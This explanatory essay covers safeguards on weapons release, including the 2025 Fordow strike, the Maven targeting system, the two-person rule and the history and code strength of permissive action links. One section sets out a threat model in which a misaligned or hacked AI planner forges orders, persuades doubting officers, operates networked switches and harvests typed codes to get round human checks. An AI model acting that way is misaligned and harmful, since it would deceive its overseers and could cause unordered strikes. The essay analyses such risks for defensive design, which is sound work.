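# Hardware interlocks, two-person rules and positive control over weapons release

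## The steps between a plan and a weapon's effect

Armed forces put barriers between the decision to use a weapon and the weapon's effect. Some are devices, such as interlocks, which block a step like closing a firing circuit until a separate condition holds. Others are rules about people, such as the two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people at a task, each able to detect a wrong act by the other. All of them serve what the military calls positive control, the assurance that forces use a weapon when, and only when, an authorised person has ordered it.

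Nuclear weapons have the most elaborate barriers, many of them dating from the Cold War, when designers worried about crashes, thieves and officers acting on their own. Conventional bombs, missiles and armed drones have simpler ones. For most of that history, people did the planning. Software now does much of it, and the early designers did not consider that an intruder might take over the software that finds targets and drafts strikes, that a fault might corrupt it, or that it might come to pursue aims of its own. Whether the barriers would hold in these cases depends on what each one consists of and where it sits between a plan and an explosion.

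### One strike from proposal to detonation

American bombers struck Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, in the early hours of 22 June 2025. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the operation at press conferences on 22 and 26 June. Iran Watch's transcript of the first covers the order and the flight, and its transcript of the second covers the target, the bombs and the people who handled them.

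The first step, long before the others, was to study the target. In 2009 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which specialises in deeply buried targets, assigned one officer to study a construction project in the Iranian mountains. A colleague joined soon after, and for more than fifteen years the pair studied the site's geology, vent shafts and electrical systems and tracked every piece of equipment that went in or out. They realised that the United States had no bomb able to destroy the site, and worked with industry to develop the 30,000-pound GBU-57, which only the B-2 bomber drops.

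President Trump ordered the strike. US doctrine puts the decision to strike in the middle of the targeting process. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's student guide to targeting lists target development as phase two, analysis of available capabilities as phase three and the commander's decision as phase four. In the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the joint manual on targeting, mission planning follows in phase five, together with execution. Staff can therefore settle many details of a strike after the commander authorises it.

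Next, someone has to send the order. In routine air operations this is an air tasking order, which assigns missions to units. The U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-60 Targeting* treats producing and distributing it as a separate stage. Nuclear forces receive a coded emergency action message instead. At Fordow, the order went to U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and very few people in Washington knew the timing.

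Weapons crews then built the bombs, and load crews put them aboard the aircraft. Seven B-2s, each with a crew of two, left the continental United States around midnight and flew for eighteen hours with minimal communications. The lead aircraft released two bombs at about 2:10 a.m. Iranian time. The force dropped fourteen bombs in all, on two sites.

Caine left out two steps, arming the weapon and arming its fuze. Arming a weapon means putting it into a state in which its release can lead to an explosion, and in a crewed aircraft the crew normally does this. The fuze, the device that sets off the explosive, arms separately, usually only after the weapon has left the aircraft. Nuclear warheads have a similar feature. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes a sensing subsystem that keeps the arming circuit from working until the warhead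 has experienced the conditions of its own flight, such as the acceleration of a missile.

The aircrews' part in the Fordow strike ended when they released the bombs, and the fuzes then detonated them without human action. The planners had given every bomb its own impact angle, heading and fuze delay. A longer delay lets the bomb travel deeper before it explodes. At each of the two shafts they had chosen, the first bomb knocked away a concrete cap. Four more were to fall down the open shaft at over 1,000 feet per second and explode in the tunnels, with a sixth in reserve in case an earlier one failed. The fuze settings came from years of modelling, and anyone who doubted them had to say so before release.

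The steps need not come in this order. On the Monday after the strike, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American Patriot batteries defended. According to Caine, a crew outside the vehicles had already turned a key that gave control of the interceptor missiles to a young lieutenant inside, who would have about two minutes to act once an attack came. So a person did perform a physical act in that chain, but before there was anything to shoot at.

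### The planning layer and the compromised planner

Two officers spent fifteen years working on Fordow. On 28 February 2026 the United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the system's help, a tenfold increase over earlier methods.

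Maven, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, gathers satellite images, drone video and other intelligence onto one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks a target, compares the aircraft or launchers in the area by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options. Large language models answer questions about the battlefield and help develop courses of action.

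Senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets in the Iran war and helped to choose the weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven also helps the chain of command approve strikes, according to a 2024 Pentagon release cited in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

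This puts the first three steps of the chain (proposal, approval and order) within reach of one program and reduces the number of people involved. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war, but the trend toward smaller staffs is clear enough. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes an official as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems by September 2026. None of these accounts describes Maven physically handling weapons.

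The planning layer is all software that proposes targets, writes strike plans or drafts orders, including the AI models inside it. A compromised planner is a planning layer whose output serves someone or something other than its lawful users. The cause may be hacking, a fault or misaligned goals, and a lock works the same way in each case.

Testing a barrier requires an assumption about what the planner can do, and a pessimistic assumption is more useful than a realistic one. The assumption here is that a compromised planner can write anything its users read, including target files, plans, correctly formatted messages, advice, and a persuasive reply to an officer who doubts that advice. It can also send commands on any network it reaches. It cannot handle physical objects, and it does not have codes that people have kept from it.

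Both limits can be bypassed. A planner without hands can still move a switch if the switch has a networked motor. A code stays secret only until someone types it into a machine that the planner can read. The planner can also send people false orders. A technician who believes a false order will do the physical work, and an officer who believes one may reveal the code.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense wants a nuclear weapon always to detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never in any other environment or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule. Conventional weapons have no such formal motto, but their users also want to prevent bombs from failing to drop or dropping by themselves.

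The two aims conflict, partly because each lock can fail to open when it should. If a weapon sits behind four locks and each opens 99 times out of 100 when it should, all four open together only about 96 times out of 100. An independent second route to launch would recover most of that loss, but it would also add a second way for a thief or a fault to launch the weapon.

Lost communications make the conflict sharper. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the US Air Force chief of staff described a "Fail Safe" concept, under which bombers on alert could take off on warning but would not go on to their targets without a specific instruction. A crew that hears nothing turns back. Silence could mean that no one has ordered an attack, or that an enemy has destroyed the headquarters that would have ordered it. Turning back is right in the first case but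 defeats the purpose of the force in the second. The Air Force put "never" ahead of "always" in this situation.

Governments face a similar trade-off when they decide how early to hand over the ability to fire. Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver, in *The Fulcrum of Fragility*, a study of command systems in smaller nuclear powers, point out that every state must eventually delegate control to the people who deliver the weapon. Delegating in peacetime keeps the arsenal usable even after an attack on the leadership, but leaves little beyond professional discipline to prevent unwanted use. Delegating late in a crisis makes misuse much harder, but an enemy who kills the leaders first may prevent any reply. States that delegate early in a crisis face some of both dangers, and must transfer control just as confusion sets in.

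An article in War on the Rocks raises the concern that training crews to expect a surprise attack could bias them towards "always" during the next false alarm. It describes two American false alarms, one caused by a wrongly installed training tape and the other by a 46-cent computer chip, each of which produced a warning of 200 or more Soviet missiles.

Some measures serve both aims. Jason Wiese, an airman writing for the missile wing in which he served, explains in *The myth of the big red button* that the Air Force's screening programme for missile crews removes people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to turn their keys when ordered to. More often, a measure that advances one aim hinders the other. Berghofer recounts that an independent commission reviewing American nuclear command between 1990 and 1992 had to assess both its assurance against unauthorised use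 and its timely, reliable execution of authorised use.

"Positive control" is confusing because people use it in two senses. The wider sense covers both halves of the rule. The Department of Defense uses it in roughly this way when it writes that weapons must be safe, secure and under positive control. It also says that whoever has custody of a weapon, meaning physical possession and responsibility for access to it, must secure it so as to maintain positive control at all times, which concerns the "never" half. The missile officers whom Wiese interviewed use the term more narrowly, to mean the ability to launch on the president's order despite any obstacle. They call preventing a launch without that order "nuclear surety". John R. Harvey, a former Pentagon official, avoids the ambiguity by naming both halves, writing that the command system must assure positive and negative control even under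 the stress of a nuclear crisis.

A force could truthfully report perfect positive control in the narrow sense while having no protection against a forged order. The wider sense is safer, and its "only when" half is called negative control. A compromised planner threatens both halves, since it could cause a strike that nobody ordered or quietly stop one that somebody did. Extra barriers help prevent unordered strikes but can make it easier to stop ordered ones.

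### Three questions and a bank vault

Three questions show how much a barrier adds against a compromised planner.

1. Does it need a secret the planner lacks, such as a code that people keep off every network the planner reaches?
2. Does it need a physical act by a person, such as turning a key or carrying a bomb to an aircraft?
3. Does it rest on a human judgement that the planner itself informs?

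A yes to either of the first two questions counts in the barrier's favour, but a yes to the third counts against it and can cancel out the other two.

The same point applies to a bank vault with two locks, where two clerks each hold one key and must turn them together. The clerks open the vault when a payment instruction appears on the bank's system, and both read the same instruction. Suppose the payment software is compromised and displays an instruction to hand a large sum to a courier.

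Opening the vault requires no secret, because its locks take metal keys rather than a combination. It does require two physical acts, and the software can perform neither. The second key would be excellent protection against a thief in the corridor or one dishonest clerk. But both clerks are honest, and they turn their keys because they believe an instruction that the software wrote.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that each clerk wrongly accepts a forged instruction one time in 100. If their mistakes were independent, a forgery would get past both one time in 10,000. But if one in ten of each clerk's mistakes happens because the forgery is good enough to fool anybody, both clerks will accept a forgery at least one time in 1,000, ten times as often. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or deception defeats several safeguards at once. A third clerk with a third key would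 barely change the figure if all three read the same screen.

Adding a secret helps only if the person who guards it has separate information. Suppose a bank's head office keeps a combination and reads it out over the telephone for each genuine payment. If head office first checks with the customer, it can catch a forged payment. If the employee at head office only checks that the payment appears in the same system, the combination adds very little safety.

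Automation can remove the need for a person to act without changing how a vault door looks. If a bank replaces its two keys with motorised bolts controlled over its own network, software can open the door without anyone turning a key.

The cheapest improvement is for one clerk to ring the customer on a number from a paper file, so that the clerk's judgement rests on something the software did not write. The drawback is that a genuine payment has to wait when the customer is on a long flight with the phone off.

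## The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, the US Department of Defense requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must hold a security clearance, be certified under a reliability programme, understand the task, and be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other.

*Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), a U.S. Department of Energy order for the plants that assemble and dismantle warheads, requires the strictest form of the rule when a warhead is most vulnerable, such as when its conventional high explosive is exposed. Nobody may then be alone within about six feet of it. One person reads the procedure aloud, the pair performs the operation, and they record it only after it is done. If the two cannot step back from the weapon during the reading, a third person must read. Both members of the pair watch every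 operation and are responsible for its safety. When a closed container or a special cover shields the weapon, the pair may watch over a wider zone instead, and a weapon behind a dual-lock system does not need a pair.

### Where the rule came from

Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history for the Sandia weapons laboratory, found the two-person rule in use among people who looked after other people's money long before the Cold War, when some security writers say it began. In 1855 a British railway carried gold from London towards Paris in safes with two locks, and it kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the moving train. A thief named Edward Ager got a wax impression of one key from an accomplice on the railway's staff. He made his own impression of the other, which an employee kept in an unlocked cupboard.

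In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed a safe-deposit vault. Its members worried at least as much about lawsuits as about thieves, since a company that handled boxes properly could answer a customer who claimed the staff had robbed him. By 1914 a safe-deposit box ordinarily opened only with the customer's key and the company's together.

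Pedersen found nothing comparable in military papers before 1962. That year, Jerome Wiesner, who chaired President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee, listed the dangers that coded locks on nuclear weapons should guard against, starting with "an individual psychotic". Pedersen suspects that the armed forces and other industries copied the banks, but he has no document that shows this and says earlier military papers may exist. The requirement that each person be able to recognise a wrong act seems to have come later. A 1979 Navy report on nuclear security omits it, but Air Force instructions dating back to at least 1993 include it.

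Other industries use variations of the rule. Casinos count cash in front of people from unrelated organisations, often a cashier and a state gaming official, who have less reason to cover for each other. Pedersen also describes an experimental system for computer administrators in which a change takes effect only if two people each make it separately, which is stricter than having the second person approve the first person's work. When the researchers asked test users to hide a backdoor in the system, they chose different methods and places, so no two changes matched and the system caught them all.

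### Who may be one of the two

A partner who is drunk, deep in debt or disloyal adds little protection, so the Departments of Defense and Energy screen the people they pair. *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the Department of Defense's rules, and the Department of Energy runs a counterpart called the Human Reliability Program. In the military version, a certifying official judges each candidate on a security investigation, medical and personnel records, a drug test and a face-to-face interview. Candidates must show sound judgement, emotional stability and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty". The military programme covers submarine commanders and crane operators, but not a unit's clerks and cooks, who have no access to the weapons.

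After certification, the official must keep observing each person's behaviour, and members must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Investigators repeat the security check every five years, and people in certain command-and-control posts face random polygraph tests. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes the same polygraphs and observation, so the system appears to have changed little in a decade. The U.S. Air Force revised its own edition of the manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program*, to let officials make decisions more efficiently.

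Officials can remove someone by suspending or decertifying them. A suspension can last up to three months at a time and a year in total, and it does not start the decertification process. Decertification goes on the person's permanent record, and a second official must review it. Someone decertified for an alcohol disorder can return only after treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation.

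The manual bars officials from pairing two people who both hold interim certificates, which officials can issue while an investigation is still open. Otherwise, the same gap in vetting could let in both members of a team. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets that includes ways to bypass a weapon's protections, from any two-person team that may reach a weapon. Presumably a partner without that knowledge could not recognise what such a person was doing.

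Screening can miss dangerous people. Lufthansa's files listed Andreas Lubitz as "100 percent fit" to fly. In March 2015 he waited until the captain left the cockpit, kept him out with a lock designed to stop hijackers, and crashed a Germanwings airliner into the Alps. Bruce Ivins, the Army researcher whom the FBI suspects of the 2001 anthrax letters that killed five people, had passed a reliability programme. According to Pedersen, his laboratory probably had two-person control at the time, though in a looser form than nuclear units use.

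### What a second person adds

Screening lowers the chance that either person fails. The protection a second person adds depends on how often the two would fail for the same reason.

Two clerks who each accept one forgery in 100 would both accept the same forgery one time in 10,000 if their mistakes were independent. If a tenth of their mistakes had a shared cause, both would accept it at least one time in 1,000.

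The same figures can describe a pair at a weapon, where the shared cause might be a misprinted procedure or a shift that exhausts both people. The chance that both fail is slightly worse than 1 in 1,000, because their other failures, nine in 1,000 for each person, also coincide by chance about once in 12,300 times (0.009 × 0.009). Adding these to the failures from shared causes gives 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. A third person would improve that only to about 1 in 999, whereas halving the shared causes, with each person failing as often as before, would improve it to about 1 in 1,700 with no extra staff.

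If both people rely on the same false information, whenever one fails, so does the other, and the chance of failure returns to 1 in 100, the same as for one person working alone. The chance is higher when someone deceives them deliberately. The 1 in 100 describes ordinary mistakes, which happen more or less at random, but a forger chooses the message and its timing and can keep improving the message until most people would believe it.

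Criminals can also threaten both people at once. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each held keys and knew part of the vault's combination. Robbers poured a flammable liquid over both and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, kidnappers took over the homes of two Northern Bank officials who had vault keys, and the two men let the gang in the next day. Pedersen points out that employers had long screened such people for honesty but had given much less attention to how easily someone could coerce an honest person.

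Habit gradually weakens the two-person rule. The 1904 bankers' committee complained about attendants "taking out and replacing boxes, handling both keys", sometimes with the customer out of sight and partly to save the customer trouble. In *When your security is too secure*, a post to a cryptographers' mailing list, Bellovin (2025) reports having read that every missile launch officer independently worked out how one person could turn the paired launch keys. His account is second-hand and "every" is surely too strong, but it resembles what happened at the banks. In 1977, a rule change also let missile crew members sleep on shift, and a sleeping partner cannot detect anything.

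### When more guards make things worse

Using more than two people may not improve security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, responded in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make a site less secure.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards can weaken security. One is common-mode error, in which an added part brings in a fault that defeats the others, such as a guard who secretly works for the thieves. If one guard in 10,000 would do so (an invented figure), a force of 20 has about a 1 in 500 chance of including such a person, and a force of 200 about a 1 in 50 chance. The Brink's-Mat robbers had help of this kind from an employee who could not open the vault but gave them a key to the front door, details of the alarm, and the names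 of the two guards who could. The other two reasons are social shirking, where each guard leaves the work to the rest, and overcompensation, where managers who feel safer take bigger risks.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation of a simple security force that kept adding guards. Common-mode error made the system backfire, but overcompensation did not. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, so the results support Sagan's logic more than they provide evidence about real guards. The design writer Don Norman endorsed the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), adding that experts as well as amateurs often weaken the systems they try to protect.

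The most useful reply to Sagan was Matthew Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Bunn largely agreed with Sagan and suggested further ways a larger force could do harm, such as by weakening the guards' belief that they are valued members of a team. Interviews with guards at some commercial nuclear plants gave some evidence that such harm had followed the security increases after 2001. But Bunn also observed, as Sagan had conceded, that these arguments show only that managers must think carefully about how many guards they need, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

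Airlines had a similar dispute after the Germanwings crash. Canada and the United States required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant, for example, would step in when one pilot left. European pilots objected that the stand-in might not have passed the same checks as pilots and could not fly the aircraft. In a survey of mostly pilots, many answered that the rule "introduces more risks than it mitigates", and in late 2016 the European regulator proposed leaving the choice to each airline. The pilots had a point, because the stand-in had the access that Sagan worried about without the knowledge that the nuclear version of the rule requires.

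### Two honest people and one false order

The Department of Energy states the rule's purpose narrowly, as ensuring that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The rule is a strong barrier against one rogue or mistaken person because the partner is close by, understands the work and has a duty to step in. It also helps against a compromised planner that needs a human accomplice, since a planner that bribed or blackmailed one technician would still have to corrupt a second person on the same team.

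But a false order gets past a certified pair just as the forged payment instruction got past the bank clerks. If both technicians believe the order, they follow the approved procedure, and neither sees the other do anything wrong.

Some of the surrounding rules protect the information that the pair shares. Both members of a warhead team work from one written procedure, so an error in it would affect both. The Department of Energy therefore requires a review of each new procedure by the weapon's designers and a separate safety evaluation before anyone changes an approved operation. These checks help ensure that a team does a job correctly, but they do not confirm that the job was authorized.

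The standards in the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction now call for preventing unauthorised access and actions "by physical or digital means". But the two-person rule applies to access, which the instruction defines as close proximity to a weapon, and two people standing beside a weapon are badly placed to notice a change in software.

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to let software count as one of the two people at a nuclear weapon. The nearest thing is a 2009 finding by a Defense Science Board task force that video monitoring in biology laboratories could detect and deter misconduct better than a second person. The task force also found that the two-person rule was costly and put the second person in physical danger, though it thought the rule might still help against insiders. For warheads, the Department of Energy leaves a small opening, since it may authorise "other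 means" of achieving the strictest coverage after a safety evaluation. However, any team member needs a certificate from the Human Reliability Program, which tests physical and mental suitability, criteria with no obvious meaning for software.

A camera extends the sight of the person watching it, but software that judged the pictures itself would replace the second person's judgement, which is a much bigger change. The software would not fall asleep, and nobody could coerce it by taking relatives hostage, but identical copies at every site would share every fault. If it relied on the planning layer to know which work was authorised, it would be checking a compromised planner's order against that planner's own records.

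## Permissive action links and other coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming until someone enters the right code. The two-person rule fails when both people believe the same false order, but with a PAL they still cannot arm the weapon unless somebody gives them the code. The United States developed these locks out of a different concern, that its allies had American bombs on their aircraft.

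### Why the locks were built

In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the American nuclear weapons stationed in Western Europe. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed Los Alamos, went as scientific adviser. In a 2005 interview for the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew described allied aircraft standing on the runway with American bombs attached, ready to take off on five minutes' notice. The bombs were legally in American custody, which in practice meant one soldier of eighteen or nineteen with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the four pilots came out and climbed into their aircraft, and decided the arrangement was ridiculous. Gizmodo, drawing on the National Security Archive, reports that Agnew told a guard at a West German base to shoot at the weapons themselves.

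The lock came out of work on electrical safety. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001), a history by a retired Sandia safety engineer, two of the laboratory's engineers had briefed Agnew earlier in 1960 on parts for electrical safety. One was a switch inside the weapon that closed only when it received a particular series of pulses from outside. It suited demolition charges, which never fly and so can't use a sensor that detects flight. After the European trip, Agnew saw that the same switch could stop an ally from using a bomb. Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions evidence that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation had the idea earlier, in 1957 or 1958, but did not pursue it.

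Agnew and Don Cotter of Sandia then showed the Joint Committee a rough model that did not work. In rehearsal the green light had come on when the red one should have, so Agnew changed what he told the committee to look for.

The armed forces strongly opposed the lock. According to Agnew, they objected that it implied nobody trusted them and that the code might not arrive. Agnew replied to the second objection that they were not supposed to go without the code anyway. One Air Force general, John D. Stevenson, liked the lock because a commander who did not have to worry about unauthorised use could spread weapons out instead of keeping them under guard in one place. Three high-level committees studied the matter in 1961 and 1962, and some of the studies concluded that guards and procedures were enough. The services also insisted on changing the device's name from "prescribed" action link to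 "permissive" action link.

President Kennedy settled the argument on 6 June 1962 with the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), choosing the largest of five programmes costed in an attached paper by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. It covered every American nuclear weapon assigned to NATO, including those on aircraft carriers in European waters, for $23.4 million, with completion in August 1964. The smallest would have locked the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, for $2.9 million.

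Wiesner listed four problems in order of increasing difficulty: a lone psychotic, the legal requirement of American control, unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis, and seizure by an organised group or a foreign power. He thought the available hardware would probably be decisive against the lone psychotic and would deter the troops. It could not deal fully with seizure, which required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

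Installation was slow. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no coded locks, and on Kennedy's orders the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy them rather than allow a launch without the president's permission. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of other projects. A letter from the Department of Defense (1964), written a month before the original completion date, set out a modified schedule with requirements running into 1966. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) fought each other, the US Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical weapons still lacked PALs. Installing them took two more years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination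 locks, so the installation finished in 1976 presumably included such locks.

### From combination locks to twelve digits

The mechanical locks were a stopgap. On bombs that could not easily take an electrical device, a combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug, and the plug was kept in a safe that could destroy its contents. Wiesner's programme included no lock for the Davy Crockett, a missile meant for use near the front, because it was so small that a lock was difficult to fit.

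The electrical locks come in lettered categories. The State Department's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), a declassified list, matches several categories to the weapons that carried them. Category A was used on the Pershing missile, and a crew had to unlock it on the ground before committing the missile to its target. Category B was used mainly on bombs, and an aircrew could operate it from the cockpit. Category D, first designed for the Lance missile, accepted any of six codes. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's reference page *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) covers later categories. It lists a single six-digit code for category C and several twelve-digit codes for category F, but its table omits category E.

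With several valid codes, a headquarters can unlock one group of weapons and leave the rest locked. Some category D codes are used for other purposes, such as training crews or disabling the weapon. Each extra code that opens the lock makes a guess more likely to succeed.

A category D lock takes a six-digit code, and six of the million possible codes open it. A random guess therefore has a 6 in a million chance of success, and ten different guesses have a chance of about 6 in 100,000. Ten is only an example, since the public lists do not give the real limit on tries. The table shows the same calculation for the other types.

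| Lock | Digits | Valid codes | One random guess | Ten different guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical, as of 1975 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Categories A and B | 4 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category C | 6 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Category D | 6 | 6 | 6 in 1 million | 6 in 100,000 |
| Category F | 12 | 6 (assumed) | 6 in 1 trillion | 6 in 100 billion |

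These odds make the older locks look more secure than they are, because they assume that the guesser stops after ten tries. Someone entering one code a second could try every four-digit code in under three hours. With no limit on tries, the same person would need about 143,000 guesses on average, or 40 hours, to open a category D lock. The security of a six-digit lock therefore depends mostly on the limit. Limits first appeared on later versions of category B. After too many tries, those locks accepted no more codes until someone reset them. A twelve-digit lock barely needs a limit, since the average search would take about 4,500 years at one guess a second.

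Long codes matter more against insiders. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the code as two parts that must be entered at nearly the same time, so that no one can arm a weapon alone. If two people each know half of a six-digit code, a dishonest one must guess three digits and has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding in ten tries. With a twelve-digit code, the missing half is six digits and the chance falls to 1 in 100,000. The second person would also have to be absent or unaware, which the two-person rule is meant to prevent.

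### Picking the lock and going round it

Most thieves would look for a flaw in the switch or try to take the weapon apart instead of guessing the code. Sandia hired people to try both of these attacks.

The first PAL switch was noisy, and its designers worried that the sound might give away the code. They sent prototypes to the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking agency, which tried for about two weeks to pick the lock and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same small division as the switch's inventor, was not satisfied and soon found a way to pick it. Stevens concluded that someone who knows the technology thoroughly may make a better attacker than someone who is merely independent of the designer. The agency's failure was weak evidence that the lock was secure, and the same may be true when a prestigious outside team fails to defeat other safeguards.

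Kennedy's order also called for research into more advanced locks, and the weapons laboratories worked on systems that would disable a weapon if anyone tried to bypass its lock. The work was difficult because nobody had defined the attacks these systems had to withstand, whereas ordinary weapon parts come with a specification. By the end of 1965 Sandia had finished the development projects, broken up most of the team and shelved the technology until a customer appeared.

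The Department of Defense now lists two kinds of protection besides coded locks. Command disablement lets a person trigger a mechanism that makes essential parts of the warhead stop working, without an explosion. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. Neither is fitted to every weapon.

Before these existed, troops about to lose a storage site were supposed to set off explosive charges attached to the weapons' outer casings. Stevens watched such exercises in Europe and admired the soldiers' speed, but was later astonished at the damage that actually destroying so many weapons at once would have done to the surroundings.

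Sources disagree about how long a modern lock would hold against someone who has the weapon and plenty of time. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief, current in 1987, that even a thief with full drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not cause a nuclear explosion without the code. Agnew disagreed in 2005, saying that people with real access can bypass such devices if they can work on them for long enough. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) supports the more cautious view. It says that PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts, and Sandia's definition of command disablement likewise refers to a time delay against a specific threat. The lock gives guards time to recover the weapon, but only if someone notices the theft.

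Delay also depends on keeping the design secret. In 1961 Stevens pointed out that the manuals and training courses Sandia provided for the armed forces weakened this secrecy by describing weapon circuits in great detail. The Department of Energy (2010) now gives only people with a verified need to know access to design information that would help someone cause an unauthorised detonation or prevent an authorised one.

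### Codes in the missile or aircraft

Many American nuclear weapons have their coded control in the delivery system. The 1996 Department of Defense manual distinguishes locks in the warhead, such as PALs, from two controls in the weapon system. A Code Enable System blocks the circuits that prepare a bomber's weapons for arming, and a Positive Enable System prevents the launch of a land-based missile. The crew needs a code from outside for either system.

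A lock's location determines what it protects. A PAL stays with the weapon, so a stolen bomb is still locked. A coded lock in an aircraft or launch system does not protect a weapon that has been removed, but it can stay locked after the warhead's own lock is open. When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before take-off because the aircraft lacked the equipment to do so in flight, apparently to save money. The bomber crews still could not use the weapons until they received an authorisation code.

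In August 1963 the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on PALs for the land-based Minuteman force until officials had considered a feasibility report. Minuteman crews came to depend on an enable code in the launch system instead of PALs. A former launch officer says the code was once set to eight zeros, but the Air Force denies this.

The Navy resisted coded locks longest. Its submarine warheads have no PALs, and for most of the Cold War a submarine's crew could physically launch its missiles without an external code. The Navy relied instead on procedures that involved much of the crew and several keys. This was sensible in some respects, because no foreign troops handled the weapons, a thief could hardly reach them, and messages to a submerged boat travel slowly and may not arrive at all. But these reasons did not address the risk of an unauthorized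 launch by the crew itself. In the late 1990s the Navy added an external code, and the Department of Defense now states that submarine crews need one to launch.

### What outsiders know about the cryptography

The first PALs did not use encryption. Stevens calls the pulses that opened the early switch a code, "but not in a cryptographic sense". A memorandum that Agnew's laboratory sent to Washington in January 1961 outlined the arrangement. A cable would run from a socket near the surface of the weapon to a small receiver deep inside, which would keep the arming circuits open until it got the right signal. Anyone who wanted to bypass the receiver would have to take the weapon apart and put it back together.

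Less documentation is available on the later types. Cotter wrote in the 1980s that the newer equipment processed information electronically using techniques from cryptology. A heavily redacted 1998 Sandia survey mentions a prototype lock that used public-key cryptography, in which one key locks and a different one unlocks, but the prototype never went into service. Most other descriptions of the later types are guesswork by outsiders.

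One guess is that the code does more than close a switch, and also decrypts information that the weapon needs to explode properly, such as the timing of its detonators. A thief who replaced the whole lock would still lack that information. Bellovin, the cryptographer who passed on the story about launch keys, has collected the open literature and found no evidence that any PAL works this way. He guesses that categories A to D were electromechanical switches and that category F is at least partly electronic, and he thinks six or twelve digits are too few for a lock to use public-key cryptography directly. He still considers encrypted firing information the best basis for a lock that nobody could bypass. Confident claims about how a modern PAL works inside, or how strong it is, are suspect.

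### Other countries' locks

Britain and France built their own arsenals and chose their own controls. By public accounts, the Royal Air Force armed its last nuclear bombs, which it retired in 1998, with a simple cylindrical key, and a British submarine crew can still launch without a code from London. Britain trusts its officers to follow orders, but France had less reason to do so early on. During the 1961 generals' revolt in French Algeria, according to one account, the government ordered the detonation of a test device in the Sahara to keep it out of the rebels' hands. Coded locks help guard against that kind of seizure, and French officials have since described coded controls, though without technical detail.

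The United States offered information on PALs to the Soviet Union as early as 1971, but the Soviets were not interested. By one account, they relied on people watching people, who were in turn watched by others, though a former Soviet general has implied that technical controls existed at some point.

Agnew also wanted to help newer nuclear states. Chinese scientists asked him about PALs, and he thought the United States should give India and Pakistan the technology once they had tested weapons. The US government refused, and the head of its nuclear weapons agency told Agnew that government lawyers considered such help contrary to the Nonproliferation Treaty. Agnew thought this absurd, since neither India nor Pakistan had signed the treaty and both already had the bomb.

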